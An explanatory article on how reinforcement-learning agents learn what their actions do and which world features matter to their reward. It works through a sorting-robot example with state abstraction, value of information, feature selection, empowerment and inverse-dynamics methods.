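# How learning agents find out which features of the world matter when they do not know what their actions do

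## What does the agent know at the start, and what must it learn?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or software that carries out tasks on the web. Designers usually build in knowledge of what the agent's controls do. For example, an engineer who fits a robot arm knows which signal bends the elbow and writes that into the software. But an agent can also start without this knowledge, with a set of possible actions and a stream of sensor readings. It must then learn what its actions do, what the world consists of, and which parts of the world matter for choosing how to act.

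According to Kuipers (1985), in *Map-Learning Critter*, Ron Rivest posed the "Critter Problem" in the autumn of 1984. It concerns a creature born with no knowledge into an unknown environment. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, turned the problem into an experiment with a simulated robot. Their learner received 29 numbers from the robot's sensors and could send two numbers to its motors. At the start, it knew how many numbers were in each list and almost nothing else. It did not know that 24 of the readings were distances to nearby objects, four made up a compass and one gave the battery's voltage, or that the two motor signals drove the right and left treads. One of the distance sensors was broken and always returned 0.2. Researchers still build similar worlds, such as *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a test for current AI agents whose interface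 shows no score and marks no reading as relevant.

An observation is what the agent's sensors register at a given moment. An action is something the agent can do, and an outcome is what follows from it. A reward is a number the agent receives that signals how well it is doing by its designer's measure. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, guided by reward. Its central idea, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), is that the designer specifies the agent's goal and leaves open how it should behave.

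### The sorting room

Suppose a robot works in a room where crates arrive and have to leave through a hatch. It has four commands, which nobody has labelled, and it earns a reward of 1 for each crate it delivers. Six features describe the room, a feature being any property of the situation that can take different values. Here each is a yes-or-no matter:

- whether a crate is within reach;
- whether the gripper is closed;
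- whether the hatch is jammed, which no command affects but which decides whether delivery is possible;
- whether the lamp is lit, which in training happens exactly when a crate is within reach;
- whether the radio is playing, which is random;
- whether the crate has a live animal in it, which never affects the robot's pay.

The robot does not know the following facts about its commands. Command 1 brings the next crate within reach, provided the gripper is open. Command 2 closes the gripper and command 3 opens it. If the robot is holding a crate, command 4 swings it to the hatch and lets go; otherwise, command 4 does nothing. If the hatch is clear, the crate goes through and the robot earns a reward of 1. If the hatch is jammed, the crate drops to the floor out of reach and the robot earns nothing.

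So the best policy is to fetch, grip and push, and to keep hold of the crate while the hatch is jammed. The robot can repeat command 2 while it waits without doing any harm. A feature is relevant if its value can affect what the robot should do to earn reward. Here, the relevant features are the crate's position, the gripper and the hatch. The hatch is relevant even though the robot cannot control it. A feature that changes regardless of the agent's actions is called exogenous. The gripper is a controllable feature because the robot can open and close it.

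### The formal model, and its blanks

Most researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Ding defines it by five parts, which look like this in the sorting room:

| Part | Meaning | In the sorting room | Does the robot have it at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, the states | the situations the world can be in | the combinations of the six features | yes, as combinations of unexplained readings |
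| A, the actions | what the agent can do | four commands | yes, but only as a list |
| P, the transition function | for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state | what the commands do, and how the hatch and radio change by themselves | no |
| R, the reward function | the reward for each step | 1 for a delivery, otherwise 0 | no |
| γ, the discount factor | a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards | the designer's choice | yes, as a setting |

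"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent seeks a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives an example in which the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 at the outset if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the discount favours quick deliveries.

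*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) makes the usual assumption that the agent knows neither the transition function P nor the reward function R. The agent collects samples, each consisting of a state, the action it took there, the state that followed and the reward. The robot presses command 4 and receives a 1, but it isn't told that the 1 was for a delivery. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) applies the same model to mathematical discovery. Its agent starts out knowing its set of actions and perhaps some general properties of the states.

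The sorting robot's task is easier in one respect because its six readings make up the whole state. Often an observation reveals only part of it. Murphy gives the example of a robot in a maze whose camera shows one of many doors that look alike but each require a different action. Such cases are modeled as partially observable MDPs, in which the agent has to infer the state from its history of observations.

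Assuming that an agent starts with so little knowledge is less realistic than it used to be. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describes starting without prior knowledge as the traditional assumption, which more recent work often relaxes. Ding points to pretrained models, which bring broad knowledge of the world to a new task and so explore more sensibly. Pierce and Kuipers themselves called their problem an idealisation, because engineers choose a real robot's sensors to suit its surroundings, and evolution has done something similar for animals. But general knowledge doesn't cover everything an agent must learn. A pretrained model may contain a lot of information about grippers and still have no way to identify, before trying them, which of four unlabelled commands closes a particular gripper.

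It helps to compare the robot's position with planning, where the agent has P and R from the beginning. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line in the same place: with the dynamics in hand, standard planning algorithms can find the best policy, and without them the agent has to learn. The planner's main tool is Bellman's equation, which ties the value V of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

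V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, only the next delivery counts, and the hatch stays clear. A state in which the robot holds a crate is worth 1, because the robot can push the crate through at once. If the gripper is open, the state is worth 0.9 with a crate within reach, which is one step further from delivery, and 0.81 without one. The planner works backwards from the delivery and finds the best command at each step without moving the arm. The sorting robot cannot compute the sum because every term on the right-hand side depends on P or R, which it does not know.

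### Three things to find out

The robot's ignorance has three parts, and curing one of them does not cure the others.

The most obvious thing the agent must learn is what its actions do. The action-outcome relation is the rule that determines what each action brings about in each situation. In an MDP, the transition function expresses this relation. The rule has to include the situation because the same command can have different effects. For example, command 4 delivers a crate, drops it or does nothing, depending on the gripper and the hatch.

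The robot may also lack the variables that describe the world. In the example, someone has already described the room using six features. A robot with a camera gets a grid of coloured pixels, and no single pixel corresponds to "crate within reach". Pierce and Kuipers's learner faced a milder version of this problem. It received a list of 29 numbers with no indication that 24 of them belonged together.

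The agent may also not know which features are relevant to its reward. A robot could understand all six features and all four commands perfectly and still lack this knowledge. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) studies a problem in which the agent may know how the other variables affect one another, but not which of them directly cause the reward. Conversely, a foreman could tell the robot to ignore the radio, and the robot would then know that the radio is irrelevant but still not know what its commands do.

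Knowing which features matter greatly reduces how much the robot must learn. Six yes-or-no features give 2⁶ = 64 states, and with four commands in each state the robot has 64 × 4 = 256 cases to learn. If it knew that only three particular features were relevant, it could treat all states that agree on those three as the same, leaving 2³ = 8 groups of states and 8 × 4 = 32 cases. Where outcomes involve chance, the robot must try each case repeatedly, so removing 224 cases saves more than 224 trials.

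Every extra yes-or-no feature doubles the longer table, so the gap widens fast. With twenty features, the longer table has over four million cases, while the shorter one still has 32 if the same three features matter. Richard Bellman called this growth the "curse of dimensionality", as Bareinboim and colleagues note. Pierce and Kuipers's robot had 29 sensors, and even if each could only have given one of two values, there would have been more than 500 million possible combined readings.

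At the start, the robot does not know which three of the six features matter. There are twenty ways to choose three out of six, and it does not know that the number is three. No amount of training will fill the whole table, because the lamp and crate features always have the same value, so half of the 64 states never occur. For example, the robot never experiences a lit lamp with no crate beneath it.

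### The crate and the lamp

Suppose the lamp and the crate agree because a pressure plate where the crates arrive switches the lamp on. A causal graph records such facts in a diagram of variables, here the six features and the reward. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* explains this to mean that changing the first variable while holding all the others fixed may change the probabilities of the second. In the sorting room, an arrow runs from the crate to the lamp, but not from the lamp to the crate.

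A robot that only watched could not draw that arrow. It would record the lamp and crate together every time, which fits at least three graphs: the crate may switch on the lamp, the lamp may signal the conveyor to send a crate, or a hidden timer may control both. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) makes the general point that observation alone often leaves several graphs possible.

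An intervention can tell them apart. Intervening means setting or disturbing a variable from outside instead of only observing it. Researchers write do(lamp = lit) for forcing the lamp on. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into the lamp, because its usual causes no longer control it. Suppose a technician forces the lamp on over an empty spot. If a crate arrives in response, the lamp was driving the conveyor. If none does, the technician can place a crate there by hand at a moment when the timer, if there is one, would be off. If the lamp then lights up, it is responding to the crate. If it stays dark, that suggests the timer controls it.

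The robot is in a worse position than the technician. It intervenes with every command, but it does not know which variables it is intervening on. For example, when Command 1 brings a crate and the lamp comes on, the robot cannot tell from this whether the command directly caused both events or only one.

Acting has a great advantage over watching, because what follows when an agent does something can differ from what follows when it sees the same thing done. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats an agent's actions as interventions for this reason. Bareinboim and colleagues show how large the difference can be with an imaginary clinic that has two treatments. The doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 is better, but younger patients recover more easily. In one version of the example, nobody on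 treatment 0 recovers in the clinic's records, against 25% of those on treatment 1. Yet if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, and if it gave everyone treatment 1, only 20% would. An agent that learned from the records without the patients' ages would choose the wrong treatment. A sorting robot that tries its own commands at random avoids this problem, but one that learns from recordings of a human operator may not, if the operator could see something that the recordings leave out.

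No single field covers the whole problem. Reinforcement learning deals with unknown outcomes and rewards, but designers commonly supply the variables. Causal inference uses data to establish which variables affect which, but often assumes that the experimenter knows what each intervention changed. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that these two fields developed with virtually no contact. Machine ethics considers features that count morally for or against an action, whether or not they affect reward. Campolo's April 2026 essay *From Nothing to Important Actions*, for example, discusses how agents might come to act morally. In the sorting room, the obvious candidate for such a feature is the live animal, which the robot will never learn to notice from its reward.

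## What does it mean for a feature to matter to a goal?

It is hard to define what makes a feature matter, even though it seems obvious that the hatch matters to the sorting robot and the radio does not. A feature can affect how much reward the robot gets without affecting what the robot should do, and researchers have used different definitions.

### Situations the robot can treat alike

A state abstraction is a rule φ that assigns each state s to a group φ(s), so that the agent can treat all the states in a group as one. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the rules then in use into five types. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the types and add a test for single features. A feature is irrelevant to a grouping if any two states that differ only in that feature fall into the same group. Otherwise it is relevant. (The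 paper attaches the first condition to the word "relevant", which must be a slip.)

The strictest type is bisimulation. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, give its two conditions. If states s and t share a group, then for every action a and every group C:

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

Here P(C | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to a state in group C. Each action must give the same reward in both states and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities.

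An engineer who knows P and R can find the groups by repeated splitting. Suppose a jam in the sorting room tends to last for several steps. The first split separates the states in which the robot holds a crate and the hatch is clear, because command 4 earns a reward of 1 only in those states. The next split sorts the remaining states by how likely each command is to lead to those rewarding states in one step. After four rounds the splitting stops at eight groups, one for each combination of crate, gripper and hatch. The lamp adds no information once the crate is known, and the radio and the animal never cause a split. If the hatch instead jammed at random on each step, regardless of its earlier state, its present state would matter only while the robot held a crate, and five groups would be enough.

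Bisimulation preserves some differences that have no effect on how well the robot can do. As in the planning example, let γ be 0.9, let only the next delivery count, and let the hatch stay clear. The robot now gets a reward of 0.9 when a light crate goes through the hatch. For a heavy crate, it gets a reward of 1 a step later, after a scale has weighed the crate. Bisimulation separates the two kinds because their immediate rewards differ. But pushing is worth 0.9 with either crate, since a reward of 1 one step later is worth 0.9 now. The other commands are also worth the same with either crate: 0.81 for commands 1 and 2, which only cause a delay, and 0.729 for command 3, which lets go of the crate.

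A coarser type of grouping ignores the weight. It compares optimal action values, written Q*, which measure the expected discounted reward from taking an action and then acting as well as possible:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

States s and t share a group if Q*(s, a) = Q*(t, a) for every action a. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that bisimulation gives finer groups because it compares rewards and transitions as well as values. The coarser Q* groups can change when the discount factor γ changes. If the designer lowered γ to 0.5, pushing a heavy crate would be worth 0.5 and pushing a light one 0.9, so the robot would have to start distinguishing them. The bisimulation groups would stay the same because their conditions don't include γ.

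The coarsest type groups states that need only share a best action, and it can lead the robot to choose the worse option. For example, suppose the robot can fetch crates from two stacks. A crate from the left stack gives a reward of 1 on delivery. A crate from the right stack gives 0.1 when the robot fetches it and 0.2 on delivery. Once a crate is within reach, the robot should grip and push it, whichever stack it came from, so the grouping ignores the stack and the robot estimates a single value v for any crate within reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching from the left then appears to be worth 0.9v, and fetching from the right 0.1 + 0.9v. The robot therefore prefers the right stack whatever v is, although fetching from the left is really worth 0.81 and fetching from the right only 0.262.

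The best policy, which is to fetch from the left, grip, and push, can still be expressed with this grouping, but the robot can't work it out from the values of the groups. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search through policies directly may find it.

Their results cover both planning and Q-learning, a standard method for agents that don't know P or R. The agent stores an estimate Q for each group and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for that step's group and action slightly towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(φ(s′), a′), where r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached.

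| What states in a group must share | Does planning with the groups find a best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | yes | yes |
| action values under every policy | yes | yes |
| optimal action values | yes | yes |
| the best action and its value | yes | yes, though the estimates may never settle unless the agent keeps to a fixed way of choosing actions |
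| the best action only | not always | not always |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower rows with a grid world whose states have a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour, but it is never the best action. An agent that has to match the optimal action values must keep the colour, because it affects the penalty for wrongly taking that action. An agent that has to match only the best action and its value can keep just X and Y. If it has to match only the best action, it can keep just X, but planning with X alone gives a worse policy.

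An agent must solve a problem before it can compute the optimal action values, so it seems to learn which features matter too late to help it solve that problem. Walsh and colleagues accept this limitation because an agent can solve a few small tasks, note which features mattered, and ignore the rest in larger tasks of the same kind. This works only if the small tasks are representative of the larger ones.

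Exact equality is also rare outside examples. Researchers therefore measure how far apart two states are, adding the difference in their rewards to a discounted measure of the difference in where they lead. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves a bound on the harm that a rough grouping can do:

error in values ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

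The learning error measures how far the agent still is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error measures how much the states it has grouped together differ. With γ at 0.9 and errors of 0.01 and 0.02, the values can be wrong by as much as 0.3. Rosas proposes that an agent start with coarse groups and refine them once its learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) compared five methods for learning the distances from experience, using 370 versions of simulated tasks with added distractions, and found that estimating the distances accurately remains hard.

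Which features matter also depends on the actions the agent can choose from. Huang and colleagues give the example of driving to a grocery store. A driver who plans turn by turn has to keep track of the lane, while one who has practised the whole drive as a single skill needs only a rough idea of where in the city the car is. Huang and colleagues prove that chaining skills together never forces the planner to track more, and may let it track less. In their simulated navigation tasks, a planner that used longer skills could ignore details of the robot's body.

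### What does the robot need to remember?

The groupings so far presuppose a list of states. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, starts from an agent that has only its history of observations, actions and rewards. A map Φ turns each history into a state, for example by keeping only the last two observations. Hutter's criterion selects the map with the lowest cost:

Cost(Φ | h) = CL(s | a) + CL(r | s, a) + CL(Φ)

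CL stands for code length, the number of bits it takes to write something down efficiently. The first term covers the sequence of states given the actions, the second covers the rewards given the states and actions, and the third covers the map itself. If the map discards too much, the rewards become unpredictable and take many bits to record, and the same happens to the states if it keeps too much.

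In Hutter's own small example, each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the present one. Ignoring the cost of the map, Hutter's formulas give these totals for 1,000 steps:

| Observations kept | Bits for the states | Bits for the rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| the last one | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| the last two | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
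| the last three | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

The criterion correctly selects two observations when it has enough data. After only 16 steps, however, the same formulas give about 38 bits for keeping nothing and 40 for keeping two observations.

In the sorting room, the criterion drops the radio, which would take one bit per step to record and wouldn't help predict the reward. Whether it keeps the hatch depends on how often the hatch changes. Suppose the robot pushes a crate at the hatch on every third step and the hatch is jammed half the time. Without the hatch in its state, the robot needs one bit per push, or 0.33 bits per step, to record whether it was rewarded. If the hatch changes on one step in twenty, recording it takes about 0.29 bits per step on average, so the criterion keeps it. But if the hatch jams or clears at random on every step, recording it takes one bit per step. The criterion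 then drops the hatch, even though a robot that checked it before pushing would still lose fewer crates.

Hutter recognised that the formula probably penalises large sets of states too heavily. He offered a second version, which encodes only the rewards and averages over the possible sequences of states, but left open whether it is the right criterion. The second version would not help with the random hatch, because each push still has an even chance of being rewarded after averaging. The example suggests that using prediction to define relevance has a general problem, because the number of bits a feature saves need not match the difference it makes to a decision.

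*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring success directly. Agents built on large language models usually reread their entire history before each action. The researchers searched for short programs that update a compact summary after every step, and accepted a summary only if the same agent succeeded nearly as often with it as with the full history. The summaries cut the text the agent had to read by up to 71% in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and by up to 57% in ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the summaries, a difference well within the margin of error. On this definition, a feature is irrelevant to an agent if the agent succeeds about as often without it, though a different model might need that feature.

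### Models that only get the values right

An agent that plans needs a world model, an internal account of how situations change. It could try to predict everything it will observe, but Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it should model only what its planning will use. Planning repeatedly applies an operation called a Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is:

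T_π v(s) = expected value of r(s, A) + γ v(S′)

A is the action that π selects in s, and S′ is the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow, and if the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model of the world does.

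For example, one possible function v is 1 when the next state has an animal in the crate and 0 when it does not. A model that makes mistakes about animals gets the update for this function wrong, so it fails the test. But the robot never needs this function to earn its reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that the model give each policy its correct value, meaning the total discounted reward the policy would really earn. The paper proves that if a feature never affects these values, a model may treat it in any way. The robot's model could predict an animal in every crate, or in none, and still yield the best policy.

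In experiments by Grimm and colleagues, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were too small to represent everything. Value equivalence also helps to explain MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MuZero's model is trained only to match targets for reward, value and policy, not to reproduce the next observation. But Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that the common objectives for this kind of training, including MuZero's, do not always lead to the correct model and values, and they propose corrections.

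### Would knowing it change the decision?

Decision theory offers a more direct test. A feature is worth observing if an agent that knows its value can expect to do better than one that doesn't. The size of that improvement is the value of information, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines as the difference between the best expected reward with the observation and without it.

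Take a robot that is holding a crate and must decide whether to push or wait. The pay and probabilities here are invented for this one decision:

| | Hatch clear (probability 0.7) | Hatch jammed (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 10 | −10 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 |

A robot that cannot see the hatch expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 from pushing and 2 from waiting, so it pushes. A robot that can see the hatch pushes when it is clear and waits when it is jammed, and expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The value of the information is 7.6 − 4 = 3.6, and the robot should give up at most that much to see the hatch. If the hatch jammed only 1% of the time, the information would be worth 0.12.

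Now suppose a dropped crate gives a reward of 2 instead of −10. The hatch still determines whether a push earns 10 or 2, but pushing is never worse than waiting. The robot therefore pushes either way, and the value of the information falls to zero. A feature can have a large effect on reward and still be irrelevant to the decision.

Everitt and colleagues also show that a causal graph can rule out some observations as worthless before anyone fills in the numbers. An observation can have value only if the graph still connects it to the reward once the agent accounts for its action and everything else it observes. In the sorting room, nothing connects the radio to the reward. The lamp is connected to the reward through the crate, but a robot that can already see the crate learns nothing more from the lamp. If its crate sensor failed, the lamp would become worth watching. A remaining connection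 means only that the observation could have value. Whether it does depends on the probabilities and rewards, as the example of the harmless dropped crate shows.

An agent can also respond to a feature it never observes. In another of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Of the two, only the school affects grades, so only the school is worth using. Race influences which school an applicant attended, so the best predictor's output varies with race even though race is not an input.

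### Two switches

Testing features one at a time can miss the ones that matter. Suppose the room has two wall switches, and each is up or down at random. Command 4 now gives a reward of 1 if the switches are in different positions and −1 if they are in the same position, while waiting gives 0.

| Switch A | Switch B | Pay for command 4 |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | −1 |
| up | down | 1 |
| down | up | 1 |
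| down | down | −1 |

If the robot sees only that switch A is up, command 4 is still equally likely to give a reward of 1 or −1, as it was before the robot looked. The same is true when A is down, and for switch B, so neither switch has any value of information on its own. A robot that sees both switches can press command 4 when they disagree and avoid it when they agree, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 per decision. A search that adds features one at a time, and keeps only those that help immediately, would keep neither switch.

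An agent can instead start with all the features and remove them one at a time. The robot loses 0.5 if it removes either switch, so it keeps both. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, tried this on a harder puzzle of the same kind. The answer depended on whether the number of 1s among five features was odd or even, and five other features were random. A program that learned decision trees from 100 examples using all ten features was wrong half the time, no better than guessing. Removing features one at a time reduced its error to zero.

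Removing a feature can also mislead when another feature carries the same information. The lamp and the crate always agree in training, so the robot can drop either one without loss, but not both. John and colleagues constructed an example with both difficulties, a pair of features that matter only together and duplicates of some features. They applied four definitions of relevance to its five features. Under one definition none of the features were relevant, under another all five were, and under the other two only one was. They concluded that there are two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if the learner predicts less well without it, even when it has all the others. A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information to some smaller set of features. In the robot's training data, the hatch is strongly relevant, and the lamp and the crate are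 only weakly relevant.

The smallest set of features that fits the data may not help with new cases. John and colleagues point out that a program searching for such a set in medical records might choose the patient's social security number, which is enough to look up every diagnosis in the records but doesn't help diagnose the next patient.

Testing features separately is still useful because it takes little computation and works well with small amounts of data. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) recommends it as a first step, and suggests adding products of features to the list when features may depend on each other. If the robot records "up" as 1 and "down" as −1, the product of the two switches is −1 exactly when they disagree, so the robot can choose what to do from this one number. But the number of possible products grows quickly with the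 number of features. Twenty features have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so an agent that doesn't know how many features act together cannot simply try them all.

### The same room with a different goal

All the definitions treat the animal as irrelevant, although they differ on heavy crates, erratic hatches and duplicate lamps. States that differ only in the animal never need to be separated, and the animal does not help to predict the reward. A model can get the animal wrong without affecting any value, and knowing about it never changes the best command. Each definition takes the reward as given, and the animal does not affect the reward.

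Suppose the designer changes only the rewards, so that delivering a crate with a live animal in it earns −5. One crate in ten contains an animal, the hatch is clear, and setting a crate aside earns 0. If the robot can't tell which crates contain animals, its expected reward for pushing a crate is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If it can tell, it sets those crates aside, and its expected reward per crate is 0.9. Knowing about the animal added nothing to the expected reward before and now adds 0.5, although the room and the commands are the same. Counting the animal as relevant under the original rewards would require a standard other than reward, such as Dietrich and List's account of moral relevance, in which a moral theory specifies which properties count.

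## How does an agent find out what its own actions do?

The basic test is to compare what follows an action with what happens without it. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) describes a version for agents that have no reward to go by, in which the agent keeps the changes that recur when it repeats an action and discards those that appear independently of the action. If the radio in the sorting room is playing after half the presses of command 2 and after half the presses of every other command, command 2 does not affect the radio.

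The measured effect of a command depends on how finely the robot groups its trials. Suppose it presses its four commands at random for a long time and, as a result, spends 20% of its steps holding a crate. A crate is within reach 40% of the time after command 4 and 67% of the time after the other commands, which looks like a modest effect. If the robot counts only the presses it made while holding a crate, the figures are 0% after command 4 and 100% after the others. In the remaining 80% of presses, command 4 does nothing, so the sorting room violates Su's assumption that every action changes something, though perhaps late or out of view. Averaging can even hide an effect completely. If a light is on half the time, a button that toggles it still leaves it on half the time, as if nobody had pressed it.

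As the clinic example showed, the robot must also choose its commands regardless of its surroundings, for instance at random if that is safe. If an operator pushes only when the hatch is already clear, the records could wrongly suggest that command 4 clears the hatch.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 of how much an agent can affect what it later senses. They called it empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it for a single step as:

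empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the action and S′ is what the sensors register afterwards. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. This makes empowerment a channel capacity, the most information that a noisy line can carry, with the action as the message and the sensors as the receiver.

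If each command always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. Four commands with four distinct results give 2 bits. If two of the commands do the same thing, three results remain, which gives 1.58 bits. If no command does anything, empowerment is zero. Chance lowers empowerment. A robot with only an "open" and a "close" command has 1 bit if both always work, but 0.53 bits if each does the other's job one time in ten.

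In the sorting room, counting only the crate and the gripper, the robot's empowerment depends on the situation:

| Situation | What the commands can lead to | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| gripper open, no crate | a crate arrives; the gripper closes; no change | 1.58 bits |
| gripper open, crate within reach | the gripper closes on the crate; no change | 1 bit |
| holding a crate | the gripper opens; the crate leaves; no change | 1.58 bits |
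| gripper closed, no crate | the gripper opens; no change | 1 bit |

An agent can also look further ahead by treating each sequence of actions as a single action. From the first row, the agent can reach any of the four situations in two presses, so two-step empowerment is 2 bits. The number of sequences grows quickly with their length. In a maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which the agent can react to what it observes along the way. Empowerment in this version is at most the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions, or 6 bits for three presses with four commands to choose from.

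Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can sense. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot perceive the effect because it has no sensor for the box's location. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets the designer choose which parts of the future state to count. This choice matters in the sorting room, where a jammed hatch leaves every number in the table unchanged, because command 4 ends with an open gripper and no crate within reach whether the crate went through the hatch or fell on the floor.

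To calculate empowerment, an agent needs the probability of each result given each action, which the robot lacks at the start. Salge and colleagues say they designed the measure for picking out good situations once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, not for exploring.

### Working backwards from the result

One way to learn the action-outcome relation is to train a forward model, which predicts the next observation from the present one and the action. With a camera, that means predicting everything in view. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, describe an agent walking beside a pond. Its camera shows ducks, ripples and changing sunlight, none of which it affects and none of which affects its walking. They call such things exogenous noise. Formally, the state splits into an endogenous part s and an exogenous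 part e, which change separately:

P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e)

A duck on the left now will probably still be on the left in a second, so a model that looks for predictable patterns will find plenty in the ducks' positions. It may end up with a separate state for every arrangement of ducks.

An inverse model avoids this by predicting the action from the observations before and after it. In the sorting room, a gripper that was open and is now closed is evidence of command 2, while the radio does not help identify any command. Researchers train the model together with an encoder, a program that compresses each observation into a code. If the code has to be small, the encoder leaves out information about the radio.

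If an inverse model is trained only on single steps, the encoder can discard too much information. For example, suppose a cart moves around a ring of six stations, numbered clockwise from 1 to 6, with commands for clockwise, anticlockwise and stay. The encoder gives opposite stations the same code, so 1 and 4 are both "I", 2 and 5 are both "J", and 3 and 6 are both "K". A move from I to J is always clockwise, a move from I to K is always anticlockwise, and I to I means the cart stayed. Each transition from J or K also corresponds to only one command. The inverse model can therefore predict every command perfectly, even though the code doesn't show which of two opposite stations the cart is at.

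The ring example, without the stay command, comes from Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. They also saw the problem on a real robot arm that moved among nine positions, where a one-step inverse model merged the three positions in the middle row.

### Looking several steps ahead

Efroni and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Predictive Path Elimination, or PPE. It predicts the whole sequence of actions, or path, that led to an observation. Suppose a technician resets the sorting room before each attempt, with the gripper open and no crate within reach. The procedure is:

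1. The robot tries each of the four commands many times and records what it observes afterwards.
2. A classifier learns to predict from the observation which command the robot pressed. Commands 3 and 4 both leave the room as it was, so the classifier cannot separate them, and PPE drops one.
3. The robot extends the three remaining paths by each of the four commands, which makes twelve paths of two steps. These end in only four combinations of crate and gripper, so PPE drops eight.
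4. It repeats this for each further step.

From then on the robot never has to test more than 16 paths at a time. Without the elimination, there would be over a million paths of ten commands.

The number of attempts PPE needs grows with S²A²H, apart from a logarithmic factor, where S is the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. It does not depend directly on the number of exogenous states. However, the proof requires that every attempt start in nearly the same way and that actions have nearly certain results. With four endogenous states and ten steps, the transition probabilities can differ from those of a deterministic rule by at most 1/160.

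Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a simulated combination lock, where the agent must choose correctly among ten actions at every step and one mistake ruins the attempt. They gave each method 500,000 attempts to reach half the best possible score. PPE succeeded on locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. A method based on one-step inverse models and another based on bisimulation (grouping by rewards and transitions) failed even at 5 steps. A standard reinforcement learning method with a bonus for exploring solved only the 5-step and 10-step locks.

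Lamb and colleagues dropped the resets, which are impractical for most real robots. Their method, AC-State, learns from one continuous run. It takes two observations k steps apart and predicts only the first action of the k, by minimising:

−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

Here f is the encoder, x is an observation, and k ranges from 1 to K. Among encoders that do this equally well, the method chooses the one with the fewest codes.

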